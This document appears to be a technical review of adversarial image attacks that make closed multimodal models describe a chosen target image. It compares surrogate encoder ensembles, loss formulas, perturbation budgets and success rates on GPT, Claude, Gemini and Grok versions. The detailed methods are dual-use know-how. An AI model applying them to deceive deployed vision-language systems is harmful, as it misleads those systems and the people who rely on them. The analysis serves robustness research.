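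The visual-invariance augmentation contributes about as much as patch matching. It consists of the brightness and colour changes described earlier. In symbols, each version of the altered image is

T(x) = β ⊙ (s · x)

where s is the brightness factor, β holds the three random colour factors, and ⊙ multiplies each colour by its own factor. The purpose is to find a perturbation that does not depend on one particular exposure or white balance. The formula has no upper limit, so at four times the brightness a red value of 120 can become 480 or more, which no ordinary image file could contain. The surrogates therefore process some inputs that are far from realistic photographs.

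The augmentation helped most on GPT-5.4, where the success rate rose from 50% to 81%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it rose from 63% to 89%. The gains on the two Gemini models were 8 and 10 percentage points.

On 1,000 pairs with newer closed models, IAU-FOA averaged a 75.0% success rate, compared with 39.7% for FOA-Attack on the same surrogates. The augmentation can't account for the whole gap, because IAU-FOA without it still succeeded on 67.5% of the 100 pairs. Those pairs were easier, as the complete attack scored about 10 points higher on them than on the 1,000, but subtracting 10 points still leaves the rate well above FOA-Attack's. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the changes to patch matching, including the larger weight and the greater number of centres.

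### Is the transport plan necessary?

These experiments compare patch matching with no patch matching, or one kind of transport with another. None keeps the clusters while replacing the transport plan with something simpler. The 16-point gain may therefore come from using patch tokens at all rather than from pairing them well.

Jia and colleagues offer a theorem on this point. It compares balanced transport with uniform matching, which puts the same mass on every pair of centres. The theorem assumes that each source centre has one true counterpart in the target, and that on the surrogate, every false pair costs at least Δ more than the true one. It also assumes that pulling true pairs together helps on the victim model, while pulling false pairs together helps less or does harm. The mass on false pairs is then at most

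ε · log K / Δ

If this is small enough, one step with the transport plan brings the image closer to the target on the victim model than one step with uniform matching.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. With ε = 0.1 and K = 10, uniform matching puts 90% of the mass on false pairs. The bound falls below 90% only if every true pair is more similar than every competing false pair by a margin Δ of more than 0.26. Much of the conclusion is also assumed, because the assumption about the victim model is that correct pairs transfer better than incorrect ones. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the assumptions hold for any closed model. The theorem is also limited to balanced transport and ordinary gradient steps, whereas IAU-FOA uses adaptive transport and keeps only the sign of each gradient.

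A more direct test would run IAU-FOA with the same centres and the same weight of 2, but give each of the 100 pairs a mass of 1/100. A second version could match each target centre with the most similar source centre, which would also stop the attack from ignoring part of the target. If either version came close to 85.5%, the transport calculation would be unnecessary.

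## How does the choice of surrogate models change what transfers?

M-Attack computes its perturbation on three versions of CLIP at once. When Li and colleagues used a single surrogate instead, success and keyword rates fell by about 40%.

Part of the reason is that each step follows the average of the surrogates' slopes. Patterns that raise the similarity on all the encoders build up, while patterns that raise it on one and lower it on the others tend to cancel. However, one large slope can outweigh the others. If the slopes for one red value are 0.009, −0.002 and −0.003, the average is positive and the value rises, even though two of the slopes are negative.

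Li and colleagues also believe that patch size matters. They think encoders with small patches (14 or 16 pixels) contribute fine detail, an encoder with 32-pixel patches contributes better overall structure, and the ensemble combines the two. Their evidence is that they see this difference when they amplify each surrogate's perturbation, but success rates are a better test than visual inspection.

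### Leaving out one surrogate

Li and colleagues removed each surrogate in turn and attacked the same 100 images:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Removing the patch-32 encoder from the surrogates nearly stops the attack from working on Claude 3.5 but barely affects it on GPT-4o and Gemini. ViT-g/14 matters most for attacks on those two models. Li and colleagues see this as further evidence that Claude responds more to overall meaning, and the other two more to detail.

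But the three encoders differ in more than patch size. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are both "base"-size models that OpenAI trained on its own captioned pictures. ViT-g/14 is more than ten times as large and was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. Its patches are only two pixels narrower than those of ViT-B/16, yet removing it lowered the score on GPT-4o by 29 points, compared with 10 for ViT-B/16. Such a small difference in patch size is unlikely to explain that gap, so the encoder's size or its training data probably matters more.

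In the keyword results too, ViT-g/14 seems to help more images transfer at all rather than mainly add detail. Without it, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords for 56 images and all of the keywords for 7. With all three surrogates, the numbers were 82 and 13. Among images with at least one match, the share that matched every keyword was about the same, at 13% without ViT-g/14 and 16% with it.

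In another test, Li and colleagues replaced one of the CLIP models with BLIP-2's image encoder. Success rates rose on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but fell from 17% to 4% on Claude 3.5. They took this to mean that no single ensemble is best for every victim model.

The drop on Claude may have a simpler explanation. The CLIP-only ensemble in this test has the same results as the row without ViT-B/16, so it probably contained only ViT-B/32 and ViT-g/14. If BLIP-2 replaced ViT-B/32, the attack lost its only patch-32 encoder, and the drop just repeats the earlier result.

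### Transfer from one encoder to another

For M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues chose the surrogates from a larger pool that also included BLIP-2 and several sizes of DINOv2, an encoder Meta trained on images without captions. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images on each of ten encoders and measured how similar the altered images were to their targets on the other nine.

Four of the ten encoders make a neat comparison, because all are of the base size and they combine two patch sizes with two sets of training data:

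| Surrogate | On OpenAI B/16 | On LAION B/16 | On OpenAI B/32 | On LAION B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/16 | – | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| LAION B/16 | 0.57 | – | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.49 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | – |

The numbers are easiest to compare within a column. Encoders give different similarity scores to the same two unrelated pictures, so 0.37 on one encoder may indicate a closer match than 0.53 on another.

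Transfer is weak only from surrogates with 16-pixel patches to targets with 32-pixel patches. Patch size matters little in the other direction. For example, the best surrogate for LAION's B/16 is LAION's B/32, which suggests that shared training data can matter more than a shared patch size.

The asymmetry between the two directions partly supports the idea of structure and detail. A perturbation that works on 32-pixel patches has to consist of fairly coarse patterns, which an encoder with smaller patches can still detect. An encoder that compresses four times the area into each token may miss the finer patterns that work on 16-pixel patches.

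### Pairs with the same patch size

Zhao and colleagues excluded BLIP-2 and the largest DINOv2 model because their perturbations transferred poorly. They then ran the full attack with pairs of surrogates that share a patch size, again on 100 images with a threshold of 0.3. The last row shows the set they chose.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 models, patch 14 | 91% | 81% | 5% |
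| Two CLIP models, patch 14 | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| OpenAI B/16 and LAION B/16 | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| OpenAI B/32 and LAION B/32 | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Both B/32 models, OpenAI B/16, LAION G/14 | 99% | 97% | 67% |

The third and fourth rows are the cleanest test of patch size. Each pairs two base-size models, one from OpenAI and one trained on LAION for 34 billion samples. Going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches raised the success rate on Claude 3.7 by 54 points and lowered it by 17 on GPT-4o and 32 on Gemini. Chance can't explain differences that large, so patch size affects which victim models a perturbation works on.

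Jia and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with a simpler attack that matched whole images and used either OpenAI's B/16 or B/32 as the only surrogate. On Claude 3.5, B/16 succeeded on 0.1% of 1,000 images and B/32 on 4.8%. On GPT-4o the order reversed, with 16.2% for B/16 and 5.3% for B/32. The effect therefore doesn't depend on random crops or on an ensemble.

The surrogate that transfers best need not have the same patch size as the target's encoder, so these results don't show that Claude's encoder used 32-pixel patches. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both use 14-pixel patches, but in the same experiment B/16 did much better than B/32 on LLaVA-1.5 (31.4% against 11.3%), while B/32 did slightly better on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (13.3% against 9.7%). Qwen merges each block of four neighbouring patches before its language model receives them, which may favour coarser patterns.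 A closed model could also shrink or smooth images before encoding them, with a similar effect.

DINOv2 was trained without captions, yet perturbations made using only the two DINOv2 models misled GPT-4o on 91 of 100 images. This kind of attack evidently does not require CLIP's link between pictures and words.

### Choosing the final four

Zhao and colleagues started from the patch-32 pair because it did so well on Claude, and tested six sets that each added two more encoders. The sets succeeded on 97 to 99% of images on GPT-4o, 90 to 97% on Gemini 2.5 and 59 to 73% on Claude 3.7. Once both patch-32 encoders are in the set, the choice of the other two makes little difference to the success rate.

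One of these sets contained only the four base-size models from the table of encoder transfer. It scored 99% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.7, so the attack needs neither 14-pixel patches nor a very large encoder. M-Attack may instead have done worse without ViT-g/14 because that was its only surrogate trained on LAION data. Replacing ViT-g/14 with LAION's B/16 in M-Attack would test this.

The final set stands out more on the strict keyword measure. GPT-4o's descriptions contained all of the target's keywords for 40% of the images, compared with 19 to 28% for the other five sets. The large patch-14 encoder may add detail after all, at least in this combination. But two of the other sets also included it and reached only 23% and 28%, and the best of six results on the same 100 images is probably partly due to luck.

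Averaging the four models preserved the benefit of each kind of encoder. The ensemble did about as well on Claude as the patch-32 pair and at least as well on GPT-4o as the patch-16 pair. It is therefore a safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder, although on Claude 3.7 the two extra encoders brought no measurable gain over the patch-32 pair.

### Does Claude still depend on the patch-32 encoder?

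None of the pair tests included a 2026 model, and attack success on Claude has changed a great deal between versions. M-Attack, with its single patch-32 surrogate, succeeded on 26% of images against Claude 3.5 and 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, it succeeded on 53% against Claude 4.7 and 23% against GPT-5.4.

Anthropic may have changed how Claude encodes images, so that small-patch surrogates now work too. Or the newer models may still respond mainly to the patch-32 surrogate, but more strongly than before. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with two otherwise identical surrogate sets, and it succeeded 98% of the time with one patch-32 encoder and 99% with two. We can't learn much from this comparison because both rates are close to 100% and both sets included a patch-32 encoder.

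Whole-image matching with a single encoder can't settle the question either, because it almost never succeeds on this model. Repeating the comparison between the B/16 and B/32 pairs on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be informative, with a perturbation budget of 4 or 8 to keep success rates well below 100%. So far, the dependence on patch-32 encoders has been shown only for Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

### Weights that change every round

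M-Attack gives all its surrogates equal weight. Jia and colleagues suspected that the search then concentrates on whichever encoder is easiest to satisfy. FOA-Attack therefore recalculates the weights in every round, from how quickly the loss on each surrogate is falling. If L_i(k) is the loss on surrogate i in round k, which combines global and patch matching, and m is the number of surrogates, then

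r_i = L_i(k) / L_i(k−1)

W_i = m · exp(r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(r_j/T)

A surrogate whose loss falls quickly has a low ratio r_i and gets less weight. The weights add up to m. The temperature T, which is 1 by default, controls how strongly the weights depend on differences between the ratios.

Suppose the losses on three surrogates develop as follows:

| Surrogate | Previous loss | Current loss | Ratio | exp(ratio) | Weight |
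|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.98 | 2.66 | 1.02 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.404 | 1.01 | 2.75 | 1.05 |

The exponentials add up to 7.87, so A's weight is 3 × 2.46 / 7.87 ≈ 0.94. The weights barely differ, although A's loss fell by a tenth in one round and C's rose slightly. With these weights, the sum of the slopes from the beginning of this section (0.009, −0.002 and −0.003) remains positive, so the red value still rises.

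For one surrogate to get twice the weight of another, their ratios would have to differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so one loss would have to fall by 69% in a single round while the other stayed the same. A lower temperature would make the weights react more to differences between the ratios. With T = 0.1, the weights in this example would be 0.48, 1.07 and 1.45. But Jia and colleagues tried several temperatures and got the best results on GPT-4o with T = 1.

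The ratios are also a noisy measure of progress. Every round uses a new random crop, so a loss may fall just because the new crop is easier for that encoder.

The measured effect is as small as the example suggests. In the ablations described earlier, FOA-Attack succeeded on only two or three fewer images out of 100 with fixed weights. Its successor, IAU-FOA, lost 5.5 points, but its results varied by at least as much with the number of cluster centres.

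### Encoders with different training

CLIP models with different patch sizes still share a training method. MPCAttack, introduced by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, adds encoders trained in other ways. It combines M-Attack's three CLIP models with DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model whose image encoder was trained together with a language model. Wang and colleagues later used the same five models for PRAF-Attack.

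MPCAttack still takes a random crop of the source in every round and leaves the target whole. InternVL3 also captions the source and the target, and CLIP's text encoder turns the captions into embeddings. The CLIP goal for the target is 60% image embedding and 40% caption embedding. The attacker scales the CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2 vectors to length 1 and joins them into one vector, z.

Li, Xu and colleagues present this joint vector as a way for the different kinds of encoder to collaborate, with a balance that adapts during the search. The arithmetic is simpler than that. When all three parts have length 1, the similarity of two joint vectors is just the average of the three separate similarities:

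CS(z_adv, z_t) = (1/3) · (CS_CLIP + CS_InternVL3 + CS_DINOv2)

Each kind of encoder therefore always counts for a third, and M-Attack already averages over its surrogates in much the same way.

A more substantial change is that MPCAttack also pushes the altered image away from the source. If a is its average similarity to the target and b its average similarity to the source, the loss is

L = log( exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ) ) − ω · a/τ

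with τ = 0.2 and ω = 2. Early in the search, when a might be 0.2 and b 0.9, the pull towards the target is about twice as strong as the push away from the source. By the time a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, it is nearly five times as strong. (The published formula divides a by ω instead of multiplying. With ω = 2, that version would start to push the image away from the target as soon as a exceeded b, so it is probably a misprint.)

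The paper's supplement separates the effect of the encoders from that of the other changes, by giving M-Attack the additional encoders as well. These are the success rates on four open models, with 1,000 images and a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 17.3% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 31.0% |
| M-Attack with the extra encoders | 24.2% | 79.7% | 69.6% | 33.0% |
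| MPCAttack | 32.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 58.2% |

On average, the extra encoders account for about 8 points of the 19-point gap between M-Attack and MPCAttack. FOA-Attack gained a similar amount from them, rising from 48.6% to 58.1%. InternVL3-8B belongs to the same family as one of the new surrogates, but its gain was not much larger than LLaVA's, so family resemblance can't be the main reason the encoders help. The rest of the gap must come from the push away from the source image, the captions and details such as momentum. This remainder is largest on GLM-4.1V, where the new encoders alone hardly helped.

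CLIP is still the most important surrogate in MPCAttack, where removing the CLIP models lowered the success rate more than removing InternVL3 or DINOv2. Replacing the CLIP models with three versions of SigLIP2, Google's more recent image-text encoder, also lowered the success rate, even though the SigLIP2 patch sizes (16, 32 and 16 pixels) nearly match the originals. An encoder's training therefore matters as well as its patch size. Using a larger InternVL3 improved the results, but replacing DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3 made almost no difference.

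MPCAttack succeeded on only 8.2% of images against Claude 3.5, compared with 78.4% against GPT-4o. This fits the patch-size results, because both added encoders have 14-pixel patches.

### More encoders for M-Attack-V2

Zhao and colleagues added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to their own four CLIP models and kept every other setting of M-Attack-V2 the same. The success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. It was already 95% or more on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it had little room to rise.

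A gain on all three GPT-6 models is more convincing than a gain on one, but its size is uncertain. In two other experiments with nominally the same settings, the four CLIP models alone reached 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra. Compared with those runs, the extra encoders added only 4 or 5 points.

It is also unclear whether the attack benefits from surrogates with different training or simply from more surrogates. Zhao and colleagues also ran M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack's five encoders, which replace one of the four CLIP models, LAION's B/32, with InternVL3 and DINOv2. Compared with the four CLIP models, the success rate rose by 14 points on GPT-6 Astra, 5 on GPT-6 Luna and 1 on GPT-6.1 Sol. In the earlier selection study, sets with a DINOv2 model in place of a CLIP model did no better than the final set on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 3.7. So if different training does help, InternVL3 may contribute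 more than DINOv2. Adding each of them separately, and adding two more CLIP models as a control, would settle both questions.

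## How well do these attacks work on 2026 models, and how firm are the numbers?

For the revised version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on six closed models from 2026. They used 100 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16 and a success threshold of 0.3. For five of the models they repeated the test on 1,000 pairs:

| Victim model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 | FOA-Attack, 100 | FOA-Attack, 1,000 | M-Attack-V2, 100 | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 |
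|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 28% | 44% | 36% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 26% | 45% | 33% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 32% | 22% | 24% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | – | 87% | – | 97% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 87% | 97% | 91% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 72% | 92% | 78% | 95% | 88% |

Even M-Attack, which dates from March 2025, works well on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the three GPT-6 models, the two older attacks fail most of the time, and M-Attack-V2 beats the better of those two by 17 to 29 points. With 1,000 pairs, that gap is far larger than chance could produce.

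The researchers tested FOA-Attack using altered images that its makers had released, rather than running the attack again. On 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by 4 to 8 points on four models but trailed it by 8 points on GPT-6 Luna, although it usually leads on closed models.

Thirteen of the fifteen rates fell when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 pairs. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, M-Attack's rate was 88% on the original 100 pairs and 72% on the full 1,000. The larger set includes the original 100, so the rate on the 900 new pairs was about 70%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o had also dropped in the larger test by Li and colleagues. The usual 100 pairs are probably easier than average, so the larger test gives the better estimate.

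The keyword results are lower still. With M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 pairs, the three GPT-6 models' descriptions contained at least half of the target's keywords for 43 to 47% of images and all of them for 17 or 18%. On Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 51%. Only 100 of the targets had keywords written by people, so GPT-6 Astra wrote the rest. For targets with both human and model keywords, the two sets led to the same verdict on 87 to 93% of images.

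### OpenAI and Anthropic change places

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the two companies ranked in the opposite order. M-Attack succeeded on 98% of images against GPT-5 and 8% against Claude 4.0. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100% against GPT-5 and 30% against Claude 4.0. The next table shows M-Attack's results against several generations of models. The results at a threshold of 0.3 come from Zhao and colleagues, who used 100 pairs, and those at 0.5 come from Wang and colleagues, who used 1,000.

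| Victim model | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | – |
| Claude 3.7 | 37% | – |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | – |
| Claude 4.6 | – | 44% |
| Claude 4.7 | – | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | – |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with each other. OpenAI's models apparently became harder to mislead between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's became easier to mislead between Claude 4.0 and 4.6. Nie and colleagues measured 29% on GPT-5.4 and 43% on Claude 4.6, close to the results of Wang's team, so measurements from both teams support the reversal.

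Several things could explain the change. Either company may have replaced its image encoder. That could matter a great deal, because success on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 depended strongly on surrogates with 32-pixel patches. The newer models may also resize small pictures differently before encoding them, and OpenAI may have trained its models on altered images. The test conditions could account for part of the change too, since Claude 4.0 ran with extended thinking and GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed any of these explanations.

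GPT-5.4 seems unlikely to have a general defence. O-Attack, a newer attack that uses the same three surrogates and the same budget as M-Attack, succeeded on 77% of the images against this model. A filter that detects or removes perturbations should have stopped many of those images too. M-Attack may change features that GPT-5.4's encoder relies on less than older encoders did.

GPT-5.4 may resist these attacks partly because it resizes the images it receives. This would be easy to check by enlarging the same altered images to several sizes before sending them to the model. If the success rate jumped at one size, resizing would probably account for much of the resistance.

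### Reasoning before answering

M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against OpenAI's o3, compared with 99% against GPT-4o. This is despite o3's ability to reason before it answers and enlarge parts of an image with software tools, which might help it detect that something is wrong with the picture. However, o3's descriptions reproduced less of the target's detail. They contained all of the target's keywords for 23% of the images, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

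In one example from Zhao and colleagues, o3 found the center of the picture unclear and zoomed in on it, but still gave a description close to the target. Zooming in may not help much against this kind of attack because it produces an enlarged crop of the altered image, and the search adjusts the image over 300 rounds to make such crops resemble the target.

More reasoning made no clear difference on GPT-5 either. At low, medium and high effort, M-Attack succeeded on 98%, 96% and 93% of the images, and M-Attack-V2 on 100%, 96% and 99%.

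Nie and colleagues argue that reasoning can make models more vulnerable. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, and they show an image that misled the model only when it reasoned. But if this test used 100 images, as the whole-number percentages suggest, a 6-point rise could easily be due to chance. The results do support their more cautious conclusion that reasoning offers no reliable protection.

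### What a stricter threshold leaves

At a threshold of 0.3, descriptions that share only a general theme count as matches. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 as their main threshold and also reported results at four higher ones. The table shows results for M-Attack and their own PRAF-Attack on three closed models, with 1,000 pairs.

| Threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | M-Attack, Claude 4.7 | PRAF-Attack, GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack, GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack, Claude 4.7 |
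|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 23.0% | 52.7% | 92.5% | 60.8% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 47.8% | 9.8% | 33.8% | 81.4% | 40.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 38.3% | 6.5% | 25.5% | 73.7% | 31.8% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 2.1% | 13.2% | 54.3% | 17.7% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, an attack succeeds only if the judge finds that the descriptions have the same subject and are highly related. M-Attack achieves this for about one image in five on GPT-4o and one in fifty on GPT-5.4. More than half of its successes on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.5 no longer count at 0.6.

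The highest thresholds may be too strict to be meaningful. Even a perfect attack might score below 0.9 fairly often, because two good descriptions of the same scene can mention different things. A simple control would be to have the victim model describe the target image and a slightly cropped copy, then have the judge compare the descriptions. The share of pairs scoring above 0.9 would show roughly the highest success rate an attack could reach at that threshold.

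The wording of the request also matters. Wang and colleagues asked each model for one sentence of at most 20 words, which leaves little room for details that contradict the target or for a remark that the picture looks noisy. With longer answers, some successes might turn out to describe a mix of two scenes.

The right threshold depends on the claim. A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for claiming that a model reported the target's subject, but 0.3 is too lenient. The 53% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra uses the 0.3 threshold, so it overstates how often the model reported that subject. The true rate is probably closer to 47%, the share of images with at least half of the keywords.

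### PRAF-Attack and O-Attack

Two attacks from 2026 improve on M-Attack by looking beyond the surrogates' last layer. PRAF-Attack, from May, also matches patches and CLS tokens at a few middle layers. To choose these layers, the attacker computes how well each layer's gradient agrees with the gradient of the usual last-layer loss:

S(n, l) = CS( g_global, g_n,l )

Here g_global is the gradient of the last-layer loss over all surrogates, and g_n,l is the gradient from matching the average patch token at layer l of surrogate n. The attack uses the layers ranked first, third and fifth. It skips the second and fourth because neighbouring layers often contain nearly the same information.

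Wang and colleagues describe this choice of layers as adaptive and repeat it at each of the attack's three resolution stages. But the attacker always computes both gradients on the unaltered source and the full-resolution target. The selection therefore adapts to the image pair but not to the progress of the search, and all three stages should pick the same layers unless random cropping changes the ranking.

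O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues presented in September, uses a block of late layers from CLIP's image and text encoders. A language model first writes five captions for the source and five for the target. The attacker then pulls the altered image towards the target image and its captions, and away from the captions of the source. In each round, the attacker computes these scores for ten crops on each of three surrogates and minimises

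L = −μ_v + λ_v σ_v² + α · ( −μ_t + λ_t σ_t² )

The letters v and t stand for the comparisons with images and with captions. For each comparison, μ is the average score over all crops and surrogates, and σ² is the variance of those scores. The weights λ_v, λ_t and α are fixed. The variance terms penalise a perturbation that works well for some crops or surrogates and badly for others. Without the captions, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81% to 64%.

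Both teams retested the older attacks with 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.5. In each cell of the next table, the first number comes from Wang and colleagues and the second from Nie and colleagues.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23% / 29% | 44% / 43% | 28% / 38% |
| FOA-Attack | 28% / 35% | 51% / 50% | 32% / 48% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37% / 47% | 65% / 76% | 44% / 67% |
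| MPCAttack | 38% / 44% | 67% / 77% | 63% / 78% |
| PRAF-Attack | 61% / – | 69% / – | 70% / – |
| O-Attack | – / 77% | – / 82% | – / 81% |

O-Attack was the strongest attack on each of the ten commercial models in its test, with success rates from 62% on MiMo V2.5 to 86% on Grok 4.3. It averaged 77%, compared with 66% for M-Attack-V2 and 36% for M-Attack. PRAF-Attack was the strongest on each of the six closed models in its test.

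It is harder to say which of the two is better. O-Attack's rates are 11 to 16 points higher, but the O-Attack paper also reports higher rates for most of the older attacks. Its results for the four older attacks in the table are higher by an average of about 7 points on GPT-5.4, 5 on Claude 4.6 and 16 on Gemini 3.1. After a rough correction for this difference, O-Attack leads by 7 to 9 points on GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 and trails by about 5 on Gemini 3.1. Only a direct comparison on the same images could show which is better.

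### Sampling error and everything else

The standard error of a success rate p, measured on n randomly chosen images, is

SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

A success rate of 60% on 100 images has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 50% and 70%. On 1,000 images the standard error is 1.5 points and the range is 57% to 63%. FOA-Attack's 4-point lead over M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra, measured on 100 pairs, is therefore weak evidence on its own, but M-Attack-V2's lead on 1,000 pairs is too large to be sampling error.

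PRAF-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 69% of 100 randomly chosen pairs, but on only 61% of the full 1,000. Its success rates against Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 were also higher on the smaller set, by 6 or 7 points. These three differences aren't independent, since all three models received the same 100 pairs.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of images. The two teams in the table above both used 1,000 pairs, so this variation should rarely separate their results by more than 4 points, but their results for M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.1 differ by 23 points. The teams may have tested different variants of the model, since Google sells several under that version number. They may also have used different targets or different judges.

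Researchers can also reach the same model through different interfaces, which may resize a picture or add their own instructions, and a company can update a model without changing its name. Any of these can change the same attack's success rate. Such changes affect every attack in a comparison, so they affect rankings less than percentages. In the table, both teams rank the four older attacks in the same order on Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and disagree only about the order of the top two on GPT-5.4.

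Results also vary within one paper. Zhao and colleagues report three rates for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, from 60% to 69%, at nominally the same settings. All three experiments probably used the same image pairs. If so, something other than the choice of images must explain the differences, such as new random crops, a changed setting or a less consistent victim model. If each experiment had used its own 100 images, the rates could differ this much by chance.

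M-Attack-V2's success rate varies more on GPT-6 Luna, from 58% in the experiment on perturbation budgets to 76% in the main comparison. The share of descriptions with at least one of the target's keywords also differs, at 53% and 78%. M-Attack's scores are identical in the two experiments on all four measures, so the researchers probably reused its results and reran only M-Attack-V2. The size of M-Attack-V2's lead is therefore uncertain. It beats MPCAttack, which scored 49% on GPT-6 Luna, by either 9 points or 27, depending on the experiment.

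### Attacks that fail in other hands

Reported results for AnyAttack differ even more. Li and colleagues reported a 42% success rate on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, while Wang and colleagues found 0.9% at a threshold of 0.5, with an average similarity of 0.044. The different thresholds can't explain this gap. If 42% of the images in the second test had scored at least 0.3, the average would have been at least 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.126, almost three times as high. The two teams must have run the attack differently or used very different images.

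Results from other teams differ just as much. Nie and colleagues measured an average success rate of 2% for AnyAttack on ten commercial models, while Zhao and colleagues measured 22 to 39% on five models, using 1,000 pairs and their lower threshold.

Zhao and colleagues ran a modified version of SGHA-Attack, another attack from 2026. It succeeded on at most 3% of the images against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on 2 to 4% against the other three models. Those other three models' descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords for 14 to 17% of the images. AttackVLM, which hardly ever succeeds on these models, scored 11 to 18% on the same measure, so SGHA-Attack's images seem to have conveyed almost nothing of the target.

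Such a complete failure is weak evidence about the original attack, because a mistake or an unsuitable change in the modified version would have the same effect. Running the modified version on an open model for which SGHA-Attack reports a result would help to tell these cases apart. If it failed there too, the modified version would probably be at fault.

The M-Attack-V2, PRAF-Attack and O-Attack papers each rank their own attack as the strongest overall, which is another reason for caution. All three may be right about the attacks they tested, since each new attack builds on earlier ones. But researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than those of others. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran competing attacks with the default settings published for those attacks.

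### Success with smaller changes

A perturbation budget of 16 is only a convention. Zhao and colleagues also tried 4 and 8, with these success rates on 100 pairs:

| Victim model | M-Attack, ε = 4 | M-Attack, ε = 8 | M-Attack, ε = 16 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 4 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 8 | M-Attack-V2, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
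| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 12% | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |

Halving the budget from 16 to 8 lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate by 2 to 25 points. With a budget of 8, it still did at least as well as M-Attack did with 16 on every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a budget of 4, it failed on most images, though it still succeeded on more than half of them against Grok 4.7.

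Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on six commercial models, and its average success rate was 48% with a budget of 8, 67% with 12 and 81% with 16. The result for 16 appears to come from the 1,000-pair comparison and the other two from 100 pairs each, so the increases are less exact than they look.

### Can people see the changes?

Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 pictures, half of them altered with M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each one as perturbed or clean. With a budget of 16, participants recognised 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 2% of the clean ones. With a budget of 8, they recognised 27% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 7% of the clean ones.

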